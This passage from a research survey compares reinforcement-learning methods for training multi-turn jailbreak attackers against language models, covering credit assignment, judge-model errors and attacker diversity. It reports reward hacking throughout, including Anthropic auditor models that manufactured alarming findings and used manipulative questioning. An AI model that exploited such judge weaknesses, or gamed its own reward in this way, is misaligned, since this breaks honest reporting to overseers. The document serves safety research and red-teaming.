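The drawback is that a five-turn dialogue with four alternatives at each turn takes 65 exchanges, enough for 13 separate dialogues. The same number of exchanges therefore gives either four exact comparisons at each turn or 13 rough ones. On tool-using tasks, RTPO outperformed turn-level methods by 10.8%, but it also trains the turns in reverse order, so better matching may not explain the whole gain. *TreeHCA* (2026) estimates which points in an attempt are worth branching from, in order to use exchanges more selectively.

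### Rough comparisons in open conversation

Emotional-support dialogue resembles jailbreaking more closely than shopping or search does, because the other party's replies depend on everything said so far and conversations diverge from the first turn. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to comfort a simulated user and, like Park and colleagues, compared remaining returns at the same turn number. *ToolVerse* (2026) also combines immediate and future credit for tool-using agents, and compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts.

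MICA's results suggest that rough comparisons can work well. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 84.2 on a test of emotional support, compared with 73.6 for GRPO with one score per conversation. A baseline that also used MICA's turn-by-turn reward scored 78.3, which suggests that about 5 points of the gain came from having a reward at every turn and about 6 from how MICA turns those rewards into advantages.

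MICA standardises immediate rewards over all the turns in the group together, whereas MJ standardises them one turn at a time. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) pools rewards in a similar way, so that rewards keep their relative size across turns, and TROJail does the same with its process rewards. Pooling would reduce the problem with MJ's fixed weighting, because a lead of 0.02 at the first turn would stay small beside the much larger differences at the fifth.

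Zhang, Sun and colleagues also found that a score for the state of the conversation after each turn depends mostly on earlier turns, so a poor reply in a good conversation can earn more than a good reply in a bad one. They instead reward the change in score since the previous turn. MJ's rewards could have the same weakness, since a target that has complied once is more likely to comply again, so even a weak fourth message may draw a very harmful reply.

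Rewarding changes in the judge's score would address this, but it would also alter what the attacker learns to achieve. The changes from turn $t$ to the end add up to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}(r_k - r_{k-1}) = r_T - r_{t-1},$$

with $r_0 = 0$. Over a whole dialogue, this is just the score of the last reply. The attacker would be back to the outcome reward as its overall goal, though each turn would still have its own advantage.

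For successful dialogues, TRACE's deletion test avoids the matching problem because it compares each dialogue with an edited copy of itself. Its rule for failed dialogues still has the problem, because it judges each message by what was usual at the same turn number in successful dialogues, regardless of what happened earlier in the failed one. Against Qwen2.5-7B, only 15% of fourth messages in successful dialogues were safe. So if an attacker met a refusal at turn three, sensibly sent a harmless message next, and the attack then failed, the rule would assign that message extra blame.

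## How much the choice of reward changes the results

Three papers compare different rewards for otherwise identical attackers, and the best reward beats the simplest by 1 to 13 percentage points. The margins between rival methods are often much wider, but those methods usually differ in the attacker's underlying model, instructions or training settings as well as the reward.

### Looking beyond the next reply

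Xiong and colleagues compared methods from the first two views on four targets and three collections of requests, allowing three attempts per request.

| Method | Average ASR@3 |
|---|---|
| Siren | 47.1% |
| MTSA | 67.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 81.4% |
| Outcome reward and learned process reward | 83.7% |
| TROJail | 86.2% |

They conclude that optimising the whole conversation is fundamentally more effective than optimising single turns. The 14-point gap between MTSA and the outcome-only attacker is weak evidence for this, because MTSA also ranks messages by how the conversation ends. If looking ahead explained the gap, the two should perform similarly. They also use different training algorithms, DPO for MTSA and GRPO for the outcome-only attacker.

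The last three rows are a fairer comparison because only the reward changes. TROJail's process rewards add 4.8 points on average, or 2.3 without Gemma-2-9B, the target where they helped most.

Park and colleagues tested the first view more cleanly by training MJ's attacker against Llama-3.1-8B with the fixed weighting and varying $\alpha$, the weight on future credit. With $\alpha = 0$, each message gets credit only for the reply it receives.

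| Weight on future credit | ASR@3 on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% |
| 1 | 97.3% |

An attacker trained to ignore later turns scored 6.7 points lower than one that gave them the normal weight, and giving them half that weight recovered most of the loss. The short-sighted attacker came last even though a harmful reply at any of the five turns counted as a success, which should have favored it. However, it did better on average than the other two on HarmBench and StrongREJECT requests to gpt-oss-20b, a harder model that none of them had trained on.

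This result is relevant to the attacker of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who reward each turn by the target's reply to that turn and call this "proper credit assignment". Their rule gives almost no reward to a message that triggers a refusal, but it is still short-sighted because it ignores later replies. They compare messages from all turns in one group, while MJ compares each turn separately, but their attacker may be losing some performance for the same reason as MJ's short-sighted version.

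### Sharing out the credit

If the fourth view is right, an attacker should learn better when each turn gets its own advantage. Park and colleagues tested this by training a third attacker under the same conditions as their first two, except that every turn received the score of the last reply. The results are again for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Credit | Three attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply, broadcast | 97.2% | 84.1% |
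| MJ, fixed weighting | 98.6% | 87.4% |
| MJ, adaptive weighting | 96.8% | 87.8% |

With three attempts, the fixed weighting beats broadcasting by 1.3 points and the adaptive weighting loses to it. Differences this small mean little, since in another of the paper's tables the same two versions score 97.3% and 97.8%, which reverses their order. All three attackers also score so close to 100% that a better method could hardly do much better.

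In the single-attempt results, which are more informative, both versions of MJ lead by more than 3 points. Part of that lead may come from what the attackers were rewarded for, rather than from how the credit was divided. If the target complies at turn two but refuses at turn five, the test counts the dialogue as a success. MJ's attackers earn a reward for such a dialogue in training, but the broadcasting attacker earns nothing. Testing an attacker that broadcasts the sum of all five rewards would separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues analyse that method mathematically but report no results for it.

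He and colleagues found larger gains when they added the parts of TRACE one at a time. Each figure below is an average over three sets of requests, with one attempt per request and a separate attacker for each target.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with broadcasting | 80.2% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| Plus credit for successes | 86.2% | 73.6% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
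| Plus blame for failures | 87.8% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| Plus refusal penalty | 90.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% | 85.0% |

The full method gains 12.6 points, and every part helps on every target, but the first addition, worth 5.1 points, is the only one that just divides up the existing outcome reward. The rule for failures also depends on the preliminary GRPO run, and a baseline with the same total budget could have used that compute for more training. The refusal penalty is a new reward, so its 3.4 points aren't evidence about dividing credit either.

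The results also depend on how strong that penalty is. On Qwen2.5-7B, the value that He and colleagues chose raised average success from 87.8% to 90.8%, but a value two and a half times as large lowered it to 83.6%. They compared these values on the same collections they used for the main results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of the best one.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) achieves a gain similar to that of TRACE's first addition with a simpler rule. It finds that an attacker can often recover the progress of a long dialogue from only its last few messages, so its method reduces the earlier messages' share of the outcome credit. The earlier messages keep some credit because they may have helped the attacker discover what to ask. This rule raised ASR@3 by 6.9 points on average.

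The two findings about early turns are compatible. MJ did worse when early messages got no credit for later replies, but giving them as much credit as the final messages also seems to be a mistake.

### Why the headline margins are wider

MJ's main result is an average ASR@3 of 98.3% for its adaptive version, compared with 86.6% for SEMA and 86.2% for TROJail. Park and colleagues copied most of the competing results from the TROJail paper, where the attacker was Qwen2.5-3B. They ran SEMA themselves with the same model because SEMA's code wasn't available, and they replaced its original reward judge. Their main attacker was the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-4B.

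They also trained MJ with the older model, which allows a fairer comparison. Every attacker in the next table was trained against Llama-3.1-8B, and the results are for that target with three attempts.

| Method | Attacker model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MJ, adaptive | Qwen3-4B | 97.8% |
| MJ, fixed | Qwen3-4B | 97.3% |
| MJ, fixed | Qwen2.5-3B | 93.9% |
| SEMA | Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4% |
| MJ, adaptive | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% |
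| TROJail | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.6% |
| Outcome reward only | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% |

The newer model adds 7.7 points to the adaptive version's score and 3.4 to the fixed version's. Without it, the fixed version is about level with SEMA and the adaptive version falls behind SEMA. Across all four targets, the adaptive version's lead over SEMA shrinks from 11.7 points to 2.5, and the fixed version's lead shrinks from 11.3 to 6.3.

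The scoring rule also affects how the attackers compare. When each attacker gets one attempt and only the last reply counts, MJ's adaptive version scores 71.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and SEMA scores 71.1%, even though MJ has the newer model. SEMA was trained to make the last reply harmful, while MJ was trained to make all the replies harmful, so each does relatively well on the measure closer to its own reward.

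TROJail remains about 10 points or more behind both versions of MJ when all use Qwen2.5-3B. MJ's better credit assignment could explain the gap, but the attackers also had different instructions, and MJ's learning rate was ten times as high. Such details can have a large effect. Broadcasting an outcome reward gave 79.2% for Xiong and colleagues and 97.2% for Park and colleagues, with the same target, requests and test classifier. Park and colleagues' newer attacker model probably explains less than half of that 18-point difference. The rest must come from other parts of the setup, such as the instructions, the training settings or the judge that supplied the reward.

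TRACE's reported margin over TROJail has a similar problem. He et al. report a relative improvement of about 25%, from 70.0% to 87.1%. The 87.1% is for an attacker trained against two targets at once, while TROJail trained against one at a time. With one training target, TRACE scores 85.0%, a lead of 15 points. Plain GRPO scores 72.4% in their experiments, so about 2 of those points do not come from TRACE's way of dividing credit.

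He and colleagues found that plain GRPO beats TROJail, whereas Xiong and colleagues found the opposite. The three-attempt results suggest that He and colleagues trained TROJail properly. On HarmBench, their copy scores 83.7% against Llama-3.1-8B and 91.8% against Qwen2.5-7B, close to the original's 84.5% and 92.0%, although the two papers used different subsets of HarmBench. The disagreement probably comes from the plain GRPO baseline. He and colleagues ran TROJail from its official code, but their plain GRPO was the starting point for TRACE and presumably used TRACE's settings. Process rewards may add less when the outcome reward is better tuned.

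Siren's results vary even more. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, it scores 37.0% in tests by Xiong and colleagues and 60.8% in tests by He and colleagues. He and colleagues allowed one attempt instead of three, so their figure should be the lower one. They used Siren's published attacker, which is based on a 7-billion-parameter model. Xiong and colleagues don't specify which version they ran, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

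The discrepancy changes the ranking of the first two views. Siren is 39 points behind TROJail in the TROJail paper and 5 points behind in the other. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies, Siren moved ahead, with 67.4% to TROJail's 62.4%. Siren had the larger attacker model, so its lead doesn't show that its training method is better. Still, the 39-point gap in the TROJail paper can't be attributed to turn-level training.

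### How large the effects are, and how to measure them

By the best estimates, looking beyond the next reply adds about 7 points, and dividing an outcome reward among the turns adds about 4 to 7 points over broadcasting it to all of them. TROJail's process rewards add 2 to 5 points, depending on whether Gemma is included, and may add nothing to a well-tuned baseline. The third view has no comparable estimate because nobody has trained the same attacker with and without access to the target's replies.

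These effects are about as large as the effect of using a newer attacker model, and smaller than the effect of using a poor reward judge. When Xiong and colleagues trained TROJail with a different judge, its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.6% to 68.5% with one alternative and to 36.0% with another.

The estimates are also uncertain because they appear to rest on one training run per method. Park and colleagues' error bars cover repeated tests of the same trained attacker, and He and colleagues note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. DialTree's repeated runs varied enough that a 4-point gain between two single runs could be luck.

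A decisive experiment would train one attacker model under five rules:

1. Each message gets credit for the reply it draws.
2. Every message gets the score of the last reply.
3. Every message gets the sum of the scores for all replies.
4. Each message gets the sum of the scores from its own turn onward, as in MJ.
5. The score of the last reply is the only reward, but TRACE's deletion test divides it among the turns.

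Comparing rules 1 and 4 would show how much looking ahead helps. Comparing 3 and 4 would show how much it helps to remove credit for earlier replies, and comparing 2 and 5 would do the same for dividing a single outcome score. Comparing 2 and 3 would show how much of the gain comes just from rewarding every reply.

All five attackers would need the same instructions, training requests, reward judge and number of exchanges with the target, including any used for deletion tests. The researchers would also need to tune the settings for each rule with equal care. They could then test single attempts with a separate judge and report both success at any turn and success on the last reply. A fairly resistant target such as gpt-oss-20b would keep the scores away from 100%.

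The main difficulty would be the number of repeated runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, a standard significance test would need about 25 runs per rule, or 125 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. He and colleagues needed roughly four hours on four A100 GPUs to train an attacker against Qwen2.5-7B. At that speed, the whole experiment would take about three weeks on one four-GPU machine, or longer with a slower target. Using the same random seeds for each rule might reduce the number of runs needed.

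*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares dense rewards, which score intermediate steps as well as the result, with an outcome reward on tasks outside jailbreaking that are scored by accuracy. In an early comparison with the same number of updates, dense rewards led by 1.5 points. But in a planned extension to 14 pairs of runs with matching seeds, a dense reward with a low weight was equivalent to the outcome reward to within 3 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the dense rewards in a series of 43 runs beat the outcome reward's average gain, and the only positive results on other models came from pilots with a single seed.

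Jailbreaking may benefit more from intermediate rewards, because the target's replies give the attacker new information at every turn. But the published gains for jailbreak attackers come from single-run comparisons, which proved unreliable in the other setting, so repeated runs could well shrink those gains.

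## Whether a judge model's score is a sound reward

A trained attacker's success rate depends on the judge models that score replies in training and in testing, which are sometimes the same model. If the training judge makes mistakes, the attacker can learn to provoke them, and a test with the same judge will count them as successes.

### What each kind of judge scores

TROJail and TRACE get their rewards from the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama-2-13B-Chat fine-tuned to classify whether a reply carries out a given harmful request. Under its instructions, vague or very short replies don't count, and a reply to a request for code must contain actual code.

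MJ's reward comes from Qwen3Guard, a guard model. Guard models are designed to moderate conversations, so they check for unsafe content in general. A harmful reply on the wrong subject can therefore still get the maximum score.

The third option is to give a general model such as GPT-4o written scoring instructions. The designer can then choose which qualities to score, as SEMA does by combining alignment, risk and detail, but each score costs more.

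Xiong and colleagues measured how often several judges agreed with GPT-4o, using 100 requests from each of three collections.

| Judge | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 78% | 62% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 54% | 70% | 61% |

A suggested reason the guard models do worse is that they ignore whether the reply matches the request. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than accuracy. Still, on AdvBench, which supplies TROJail's training requests, even the HarmBench classifier disagrees with GPT-4o on almost one reply in five.

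### Thresholds and graded scores

The HarmBench classifier answers yes or no, but TROJail and TRACE use the probability it gives to "yes" as a graded reward and count an attack as successful when that probability passes 0.9. The probability reflects the classifier's confidence in a "yes", which isn't the same as how harmful the reply is. When Xiong and colleagues moved the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, agreement with GPT-4o changed by at most one point. This suggests that few replies score between those values, so the reward may not be very graded in practice.

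Small differences in score are even less informative. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy was 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, another guard model. A difference of 0.02 between two refusals is less than half of either gap, but GRPO can turn it into a full-sized advantage, as the first section showed.

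A graded reward may still be safer than a yes/no one. Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train for safe replies rather than for jailbreaks. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. They used Qwen3Guard, which had no part in the reward, to find harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed as safe. Such replies became rarer in all 11 training runs that used Jev's probability that the reply was harmless as the reward, significantly so in seven. They became more common in both runs where the reward depended only on whether Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5. Two runs are not many, but the result is a reason to be wary of yes/no rewards like DialTree's.

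### How an attacker learns a judge's mistakes

Let $h$ be the share of attacks that really succeed, $q$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured success rate is

$$q\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

Training can raise the measured success rate by making more attacks succeed, which is the aim, or by making the judge accept a larger share of failed attacks. Suppose 40% of attacks succeed, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. The measured rate is 41%. If the attacker learns to fail in ways that the judge accepts half the time, the measured rate rises to 68%, although still only 40% of attacks succeed.

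*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports this kind of reward hacking. Its attacker receives a reward of 0, ½ or 1 when Qwen3Guard labels a reply safe, controversial or unsafe, respectively. With that reward alone, attacks could elicit replies that scored highly but departed from the original request. The paper therefore gives no reward unless the attack stays close enough in meaning to the request. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) adds a reward for preserving the original intent.

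A strict similarity test applied to each message might reject useful preparation in a long conversation. In successful dialogues with gpt-oss-20b, He and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attacker's messages from the second turn on had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3 or less to the request.

A multi-turn conversation also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on a multi-turn attack, estimates that about 95% of its reported successes are genuine. It assumes a 5% chance that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation, but counts that chance only once per dialogue. If the 5% applies to every reply and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in five turns is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

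The next table shows the effect when an attacker actually succeeds on 40% of requests and the judge accepts all of those successes. The table holds that rate fixed to isolate the judge's errors, though in practice it would also rise with more attempts.

| What counts as a success | False successes among unbroken requests | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last of five replies, one attempt | 5% | 43% |
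| Any of five replies, one attempt | 23% | 54% |
| Any of five replies, three attempts | 54% | 72% |

Errors on the same request probably tend to repeat, so the true inflation should be smaller. But the main results for TROJail and MJ use the measure most prone to inflation, and TRACE's use the second most prone. TROJail and TRACE stop at the first reply that passes the threshold, so any false success ends the dialogue and counts as a successful attack.

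### What happens when the judge changes

The standard check is to score the same attacks again with a judge model that was not used in training. Xiong and colleagues did this for HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Judge | TROJail | X-Teaming | MTSA | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84.5% | 77.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.5% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.5% | 68.5% | 57.5% | 48.5% |
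| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 38.5% |

TROJail comes first under all four judges. Its lead over X-Teaming is 7.5 points with the classifier that scored it in training, 14 with GPT-5.1 and 25 with Gemini. If TROJail had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, its lead should have shrunk under the other judges.

The results from He and colleagues are less reassuring. They replaced the HarmBench classifier with GPT-4o and counted a reply as a success only if it got the maximum score of 5 and directly answered the request. TRACE's average success rate fell by 4.3 points for the version trained against one target and by 9.4 for the version trained against two, while TROJail's fell by 7.6. Several methods' success rates rose in their tables, including those of Siren and ActorAttack, although they write that every method's rate fell. The eight methods other than TRACE and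 TROJail gained half a point on average, with changes from −8.6 to +10.5.

This pattern fits modest overfitting to the classifier, perhaps 4 to 9 points, but the range is wide enough that it could have other causes. Under Llama Guard 4, TROJail shows no drop and TRACE drops by only 1 to 4 points. TRACE keeps a large lead over the other methods under both judges, so overfitting can't explain most of its advantage.

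When GPT-4o is the judge, TROJail's success rate drops from 61.4% to 39.4% against Llama-3.1-8B but changes by less than a point against the other two targets. Part of the drop must come from GPT-4o judging Llama's replies more strictly, because Crescendo, a prompted attacker, also lost 13 points against Llama. Results on Llama also account for most of Siren's lead over TROJail under GPT-4o, described in the previous section.

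Park and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by training MJ with Qwen3Guard and testing it with the HarmBench classifier. They also compared three judges on an attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, which was not used to train that attacker, average success over three collections was 14.2% with the HarmBench classifier, 13.2% with WildGuard and 27.6% with Qwen3Guard, so the rate with the training judge was about twice the rate with either of the others. On the four other targets, every rate was above 94%, so no large gap between judges was possible.

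The doubling could mean that MJ learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes, or Qwen3Guard may count more replies as successful whichever attack produced them. The TROJail comparison supports the second explanation, because ActorAttack, which involves no training, scored 91.5% under Qwen3Guard and 48.5% under GPT-5.1. Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring the gap between judges before and after training. A gap that grows would point to reward hacking.

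*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more targeted test for models that handle images and text. It selects the outputs that the training reward scores higher than those of the model before reinforcement learning, then uses a separate judge to count how many are reward hacks. For a jailbreak attacker, the same test would single out the replies behind the apparent improvement.

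The effect of changing the training judge is harder to interpret. TROJail did much worse when Xiong and colleagues trained it with Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma (see the previous section). But they tested all three versions with the HarmBench classifier, which favours the version trained with it. The drop therefore reflects both a poorer reward and a mismatch between the training and test judges.

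### Mistakes that judges share

When several judges agree, they may all be making the same mistake. In a study by Lee and colleagues, Jev confidently passed as safe 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. People later checked replies from the safety training and labelled ten of Jev's confident passes harmful. Other language model judges, including frontier ones, caught at most one of the ten.

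An attacker, though, can exploit harmless replies that the judge marks as harmful, whereas a model in safety training can exploit harmful replies that the judge passes as safe. In the same test, Jev never confidently marked a harmless reply as harmful. When a judge misses harm, some of the attacker's real successes earn no reward, so training steers it away from those attacks, and testing a target with it understates the target's weakness. A single agreement figure combines the two kinds of error, but *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which proposes a new way to evaluate jailbreaks, reports them separately for each classifier it examines.

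### Anthropic's auditors

The clearest example of reward hacking in a related multi-turn task comes from Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic. An auditor is a model that questions another model over many turns to find concerning behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 for this job and tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately:

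- **Concerningness.** The auditor investigated production models, and its reward was a score for how concerning the results were, taken from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri.
- **Yes or no.** The auditor investigated models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions, and its reward was simply 1 or 0.

The auditors learned to hack both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established. Training with the concerningness score led to pressured confessions and outright failures, while the yes/no reward led to aggressive and manipulative questioning.

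Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which the judge compares two investigations of the same planted behaviour in the same scenario, and this proved more robust. They also mixed in targets with nothing planted, so that an auditor couldn't do well by always reporting a problem. They found these targets necessary to keep false positives low.

In the best version, targets with nothing planted made up half of each training batch. After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the reward didn't target realism separately. The auditor increasingly relied on controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses instead of pressing for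 a confession. It was also effective on harder targets whose behaviour came from fine-tuning, in a different testing setup.

### How far the auditor results apply to jailbreaking

Auditors can cheat more easily than jailbreak attackers because they can state a false conclusion in their own words, while an attacker has to get the target to produce the reply that the judge scores. An attacker could still learn to draw out alarming text with no useful content, much as the auditors manufactured findings. The auditor study also has a known answer, because the researchers planted the behaviour, whereas a jailbreak judge has to decide whether a reply is dangerous without a known answer to compare it with.

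Pairwise judging would fit GRPO naturally, since all the dialogues in a group pursue the same request. The reward for dialogue $i$ could be the share of comparisons that its last reply wins:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,].$$

Comparing every pair of replies in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons instead of eight separate scores. Without ties, the average reward would always be one half, so even eight refusals would produce winners and losers, and the attacker would learn from trivial differences between them. Including a standard refusal in every comparison would help, because a reply that couldn't beat it would earn nothing.

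Researchers could test a judge by training the attacker against a target that can't supply the forbidden content, such as a model trained to give confident but empty answers. Any reward the attacker earned would be a judge error, so they could measure how those errors changed during training. This would address false positives more directly than adding another judge with similar weaknesses.

### The case for using judges

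Judge models often agree closely with people. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 92 of 97 replies, and that all five errors were safe replies labelled as successful attacks. In *SynChain* (2026), which studies attacks on computer-use agents, a language model judged the agents' execution logs and agreed with people on 96 of 100. All four disagreements were also false positives.

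*SynChain* finds no evidence of systematic disagreement (*p* = 0.125), but its test could not have detected a bias, because 0.125 is the lowest p-value it can give with four disagreements. An attacker can also exploit the kind of errors found in both studies. An error rate of 4% or 5% is small in an ordinary sample of replies, but it may not stay small after an attacker has trained on the judge's scores for thousands of dialogues.

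Training with an imperfect judge can still produce real improvement. When Lee and colleagues combined Jev's graded reward with a reward for helpfulness, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in the reward. The shared errors described above may affect this measurement, but they are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

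Using several judges during training should reduce how much the attacker gains from any one judge's mistakes. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, repeatedly fine-tuned models to write multi-turn attacks, and kept an attack only if it had a high average success rate across five targets and several judges, including Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini. When the judges disagreed about an attack, they treated it as borderline and had another model rewrite it. This filters out mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that all the judges share.

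The most secure reward doesn't depend on a judge model. If the attacker's goal is to make an agent take a forbidden action, a program can check whether the agent took it, as with the Slingshot attacker in the next section. But most jailbreaks are meant to elicit text, such as a set of instructions, and no simple program can check whether the instructions would work.

Even a reward that a program can verify doesn't guarantee that the learned skill generalises. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to gain administrator access to Linux machines, a result that a program can check. With a reward based only on the outcome, success within 20 rounds rose from 76.0% before reinforcement learning to 88.0% at the best checkpoint. After 1,000 training steps, success on held-out machines was down to 83.0%, or 75.0% with an added bonus for finishing in fewer rounds.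 Success on the training machines stayed high, because the agents had overfitted to them even though the reward was accurate throughout.

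## Whether trained attackers repeat a few tactics and whether they need the conversation

An attacker can come to rely on a few tactics even when its reward is accurate. A success earns the same reward however often the attacker has used the tactic, so one reliable tactic earns as much reward as ten. Each success also makes the attacker more likely to use the same tactic again, which gives that tactic more chances to succeed. This matters to anyone using the attacker to test a model, because a high success rate may come from finding the same weakness over and over.

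### How a small advantage takes over

A simplified model of training shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each update multiplies the share of attacks that use tactic $k$ by a factor that grows with its success rate $p_k$. After $n$ updates with step size $\eta$, the shares are

$$\pi_n(k) \propto \pi_0(k)\, e^{n\eta p_k}.$$

If two tactics succeed 60% and 50% of the time and start with equal shares, then with $\eta = 1$ the better one accounts for 73% of attacks after 10 updates and 98% after 40. By then the attacker has almost stopped using the other, although it still works half the time. Even when two tactics are equally good, a run of luck can favour one, and a tactic that the attacker rarely tries has few chances to regain its share.

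Rewarding each attempt separately also gives the attacker no credit for varying its tactics across attempts. Suppose tactic A works on 60% of requests and tactic B on the other 40%, and the attacker can't predict which will work. On a single attempt, always using A succeeds 60% of the time and choosing at random succeeds 50% of the time, so training favours A. With three attempts per request, always using A still succeeds on 60% of requests, but choosing at random each time succeeds on 87.5%. TROJail and MJ both report ASR@3 as their main result, yet their training gives no extra reward for succeeding on a request where the attacker's other attempts fail.

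In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much the attacks narrowed for an attacker that sends single messages. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, learned through GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the target learned to refuse attacks that had worked. By the end of the three runs, the attacks on each request were 37% to 39% less spread out in meaning. First-attempt success against the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The narrowing took time, and in two runs the attacks first became more varied.

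The changing target might have caused this narrowing by blocking one tactic after another. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested that explanation by training the attacker against a fixed target, as most research on multi-turn attackers does. The attacker narrowed sooner, losing 50% of its initial spread after 12 updates, compared with 11% against the changing target. After 24 updates the losses were similar, at 48% against the fixed target and 45% against the changing one.

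Other results from the same experiment suggest that success reinforces itself. In three earlier runs, successful attacks on a request were closer to each other at all 72 updates than all attacks on that request were. In the new runs, an attack whose nearest predecessor had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Halving the learning rate reduced the loss of spread to 30%, but that attacker learned less, with 53% of its attacks succeeding at the end, compared with 84% at the normal rate. The reward is the most likely cause, but Tava didn't prove this because it ran each condition only once and didn't vary the reward.

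### Wording, tactics and the shape of a dialogue

An attacker can repeat its wording, its tactics or the course that its dialogues take, and each needs a different measure.

| What repeats | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Overlap in word sequences, or the share of near-duplicates | One tactic in many different words |
| Tactics | Share of attacks in each family of tactics | Near-identical attacks within a family |
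| Dialogue shape | Share of dialogues with the same sequence of turn types | Changes of tactic that leave the sequence the same |

Embedding distance, which Tava used for the main results, falls between the first two because it depends on both subject and phrasing. Longer texts also tended to have closer embeddings, and the trained attacks were longer. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the estimated loss of spread to between 28% and 32%.

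These measures can give very different results. In the fixed-target experiment and its companion runs, the overlap in three-word sequences barely changed during training. But Tava found that with the changing target, a single four-word opening came to begin 83% to 88% of the attacks. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker was abandoning methods that worked.

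Counting tactics can be misleading too. Across the three original runs, the share of successes that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% at the end. In one run it reached 79%. Another run looks much more varied, ending with four families of tactics at 17% to 32% each, but Tava found almost the same loss of embedding spread in both. The attacker in the more varied run had kept several tactics but repeated itself within them.

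Multi-turn attackers can also reuse the same dialogue structure. Two dialogues might differ in subject and vocabulary but both move from a background question to a narrower one and then to the request. He and colleagues labelled each message safe, controversial or unsafe, and these labels could help measure this kind of repetition. A five-turn dialogue can have 243 different sequences of these labels, so an attacker that used only three or four of them would be repetitive in a way that word overlap can't detect. Repetition within a dialogue needs a separate check, since SEMA sometimes generates nearly the same question seven times in one dialogue.

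### TROJail's diversity test

Xiong and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the messages that different dialogues on the same request send at the same turn. For a request $x$ with $T_x$ comparable turns, the score is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} \operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\ \frac{1-\cos\left(e(x_{i,t}),\, e(x_{j,t})\right)}{2},$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the message that dialogue $i$ sends at turn $t$. Identical messages score 0, and messages whose embeddings are unrelated score 0.5. The results below are for HarmBench requests to Mistral-7B. The last row adds a reward for variety.

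| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 68.5% | 0.237 |
| X-Teaming | 82.0% | 0.238 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 82.3% | 0.199 |
| TROJail | 93.8% | 0.201 |
| TROJail with diversity reward | 93.0% | 0.248 |

TROJail is about as varied as Jailbreak-R1, whose training rewarded diversity, and less varied than the two prompted attackers, which plan several strategies in advance. So it hasn't learned to send just one message. But the comparison doesn't include TROJail before training, so it can't show how much variety reinforcement learning removed. The score would also count two dialogues as varied if they sent the same messages in a different order.

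### Keeping an attacker varied

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many choices:

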